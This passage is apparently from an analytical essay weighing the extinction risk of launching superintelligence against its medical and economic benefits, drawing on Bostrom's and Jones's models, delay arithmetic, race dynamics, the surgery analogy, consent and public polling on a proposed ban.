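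His reply justifies studying the narrow view, but the results change a lot if people care even moderately about the future. In the middle case, using his original death rate, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

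### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He calls the risk figure made up and uses it to show how the tradeoff works.

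American estimates of the value of life imply that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. A year of AI therefore costs 6 percent of consumption (1 percent × 6) and brings a gain of 10 percent, so it is worthwhile. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

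How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the cost would be 12 percent of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

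In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his simplified population.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
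|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, but longer lives justify a risk of more than 25%. The net-benefit defense therefore fails at moderate risks unless the cures arrive.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI improves only consumption, the acceptable risk falls, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But this result compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If a later, safer AI could also halve the death rate, future generations would lose little from the delay and be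 more likely to exist.

Jones acknowledges that spending on safety or delaying development might lower the risk, and that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would dispute. In *The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs*, Houlden extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

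### What a one-year delay would cost

At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay could lose at most about 62 million lives, even if AI would have prevented every death from disease, old age and accidents. That is 0.78 percent of 8 billion people, so a delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points would save more lives than it lost. If AI could prevent fewer deaths, a smaller cut would be enough.

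| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Most lives a one-year delay could cost | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.78 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.39 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.008 points |

Whether the delay is justified also depends on how much risk a year of safety work could remove. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk is 10 percent and a year's work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which justifies the delay in every row of the table. If the risk is 5 percent, removing a tenth lowers it by half a point, which justifies the delay if AI could prevent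 half of all deaths but not if it could prevent all of them. Nobody knows how much a year of safety work would achieve. If it achieved nothing, the deaths caused by the delay would bring no benefit.

Counting years of life instead of lives favors delay if AI brings ordinary cures. If those cures would have given 15 more years to each of the 62 million people who die during the delay, the delay loses 930 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in total. The cut in extinction risk needed for the delay to break even therefore falls to 0.29 percentage points.

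If AI would stop aging, this advantage disappears. Someone who dies a year too early and someone who dies in an extinction that safer development would have avoided both lose perhaps 1,400 years of life. The break-even cut returns to 0.78 points. Counting future generations lowers it again, and just one later generation of 8 billion people would halve it.

These figures cover a one-year delay. A permanent ban would give up the benefits every year, and a long delay would be justified only if the risk kept falling fast enough. If AI could have prevented half of all deaths, a ten-year delay would lose about 310 million lives, and the extinction risk would have to fall by 3.9 percentage points to offset that loss.

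### AI built for particular scientific tasks

Society could also get some of the cures from narrower tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says that AI tools could still help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

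The case for riskier general systems then depends on the cures they would add to those from the tools. Suppose a general system would prevent half of all deaths, and researchers could make it safe in ten years. The next table shows how much extra extinction risk the world could accept to have the system now, counting only lives.

| Share of deaths narrow tools prevent meanwhile | Extra lives the general system saves in ten years | Highest extra risk worth accepting |
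|---|---|---|
| None | 310 million | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 186 million | 2.3 points |
| 40% | 62 million | 0.8 points |

Bostrom's models give a similar result. If an anti-aging therapy arrived without superintelligence, it could make sense to wait much longer for a safe launch. In one of his examples, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 percent within five years, and waiting 50 years then carries a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. In reply to online critics, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but noted that it has been slow so far.

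Narrow tools may fall far short of what a general system could do. According to Amodei, much of the progress in biology comes from a few very skilled people who see a connection that others missed. A program that predicts protein structures can give human researchers those structures but cannot find such connections itself, so the number of researchers would still limit the pace. Bostrom also doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then years to spread. But cures from superintelligence would face the same delays, and his model assumes that the death rate drops as soon as the launch succeeds.

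Narrow tools can also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that specialized AI could help more people make biological weapons. A protein-design tool would still need safeguards, although it is much less likely than a general system to escape human control.

### Slowing down or paying for safety

Slower development could still produce a general system, but later. For example, stretching a five-year project to six years would delay its benefits by a year and leave an extra year for safety work.

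*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the risk created by advancing to more capable systems from the risk posed by systems that already exist. A pause in development stops the first but not the second. Extending the pause by a month is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk existing systems pose during that month. Computing power may also keep growing during a pause, so a company could move much faster when it resumed.

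A company or government could also spend more on safety. Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies commonly put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual output per person of about $85,000. Under his baseline assumptions, which include a 1 percent risk of extinction, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of national output to reduce that risk. Spending at least 1 percent, or about $850 per person a year, is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. It is not justified when the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of output during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

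### Rivals and the feasibility of a pause

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why rivals deploy too early. Suppose deployment costs a company $10 billion and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and failure would cost each of two rivals $500 billion. If the winner takes the whole prize, a racing company will deploy once the prize is worth about $11 billion, because its threshold leaves out the harm from failure. Together, the two companies would do better to wait until the prize was worth about $122 billion.

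Rivals can still have good reasons to pause together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states and finds that if losing control of AI would do enough harm, a state's best response to its rival's pause is to pause too. If the harm would be smaller, each state fears the other's lead more than losing control.

Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when competitors catch up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his models favor. Governments could impose a longer pause, though he warns that this might push the work into military programs or less cautious countries, or become a permanent ban. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do not show that the present pace is best, since racing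 also has dangers.

### Whether launching AI is like risky surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months. She might wait for a better surgeon, but each day she waits, she risks dying of the disease. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which risks the player's life without treating anything.

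The comparison is right that doing nothing isn't safe. Everyone alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough, and a delay can lead to deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented.

The surgery analogy fits less well for people who are not ill. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Launching would raise the life expectancy of an 80-year-old with eight years left if the risk of dying from the launch is below 71 percent, but for a 20-year-old with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25 percent. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and thinks that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would therefore shorten the best delay. A surgeon can operate on the 80-year-old without putting the 20-year-old at risk, but a superintelligence launch would expose both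 of them.

When an operation kills a patient, her family and the hospital survive to learn from it. Surgeons can also tell a patient how often similar operations succeed, but no such record exists for superintelligence, because nobody has launched one before.

The most important difference is that a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without asking her could not justify this by showing that the operation raised her life expectancy. Hypothetical consent might be enough if she were unconscious, but developers and governments can ask people what they think about AI.

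Häggström makes this objection, saying that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. When an online critic made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that the outcome would probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so the practical question was how people with some influence should try to improve it. He may be right about how the decision will be made, but that does not give the people making it permission to take the risk.

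### What the public has said

The October 2025 statement proposes a ban that would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and when there was "strong public buy-in." According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates. The signatures show that the idea has committed supporters, but they are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks, because people who want faster development had no reason to sign.

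Polling is better evidence. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post about the ban, reports that 64 percent of people think superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and that only 5 percent support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development." If respondents saw that phrase, it probably lowered support, since few people would say they oppose all regulation. The 64 percent figure is harder to dismiss, but requiring proof of safety could mean anything from a short pause to a permanent ban, because nobody can prove that a new technology is completely safe.

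A poll would be more useful if it described the tradeoff. Pollsters could ask people how much extinction risk they would accept for a likely cure for cancer, or how many years they would wait to halve that risk. The answers would probably differ between countries. Jones's model implies that people with low incomes would accept larger gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A survey limited to rich countries could therefore miss many of the people with the most to gain from an early launch.
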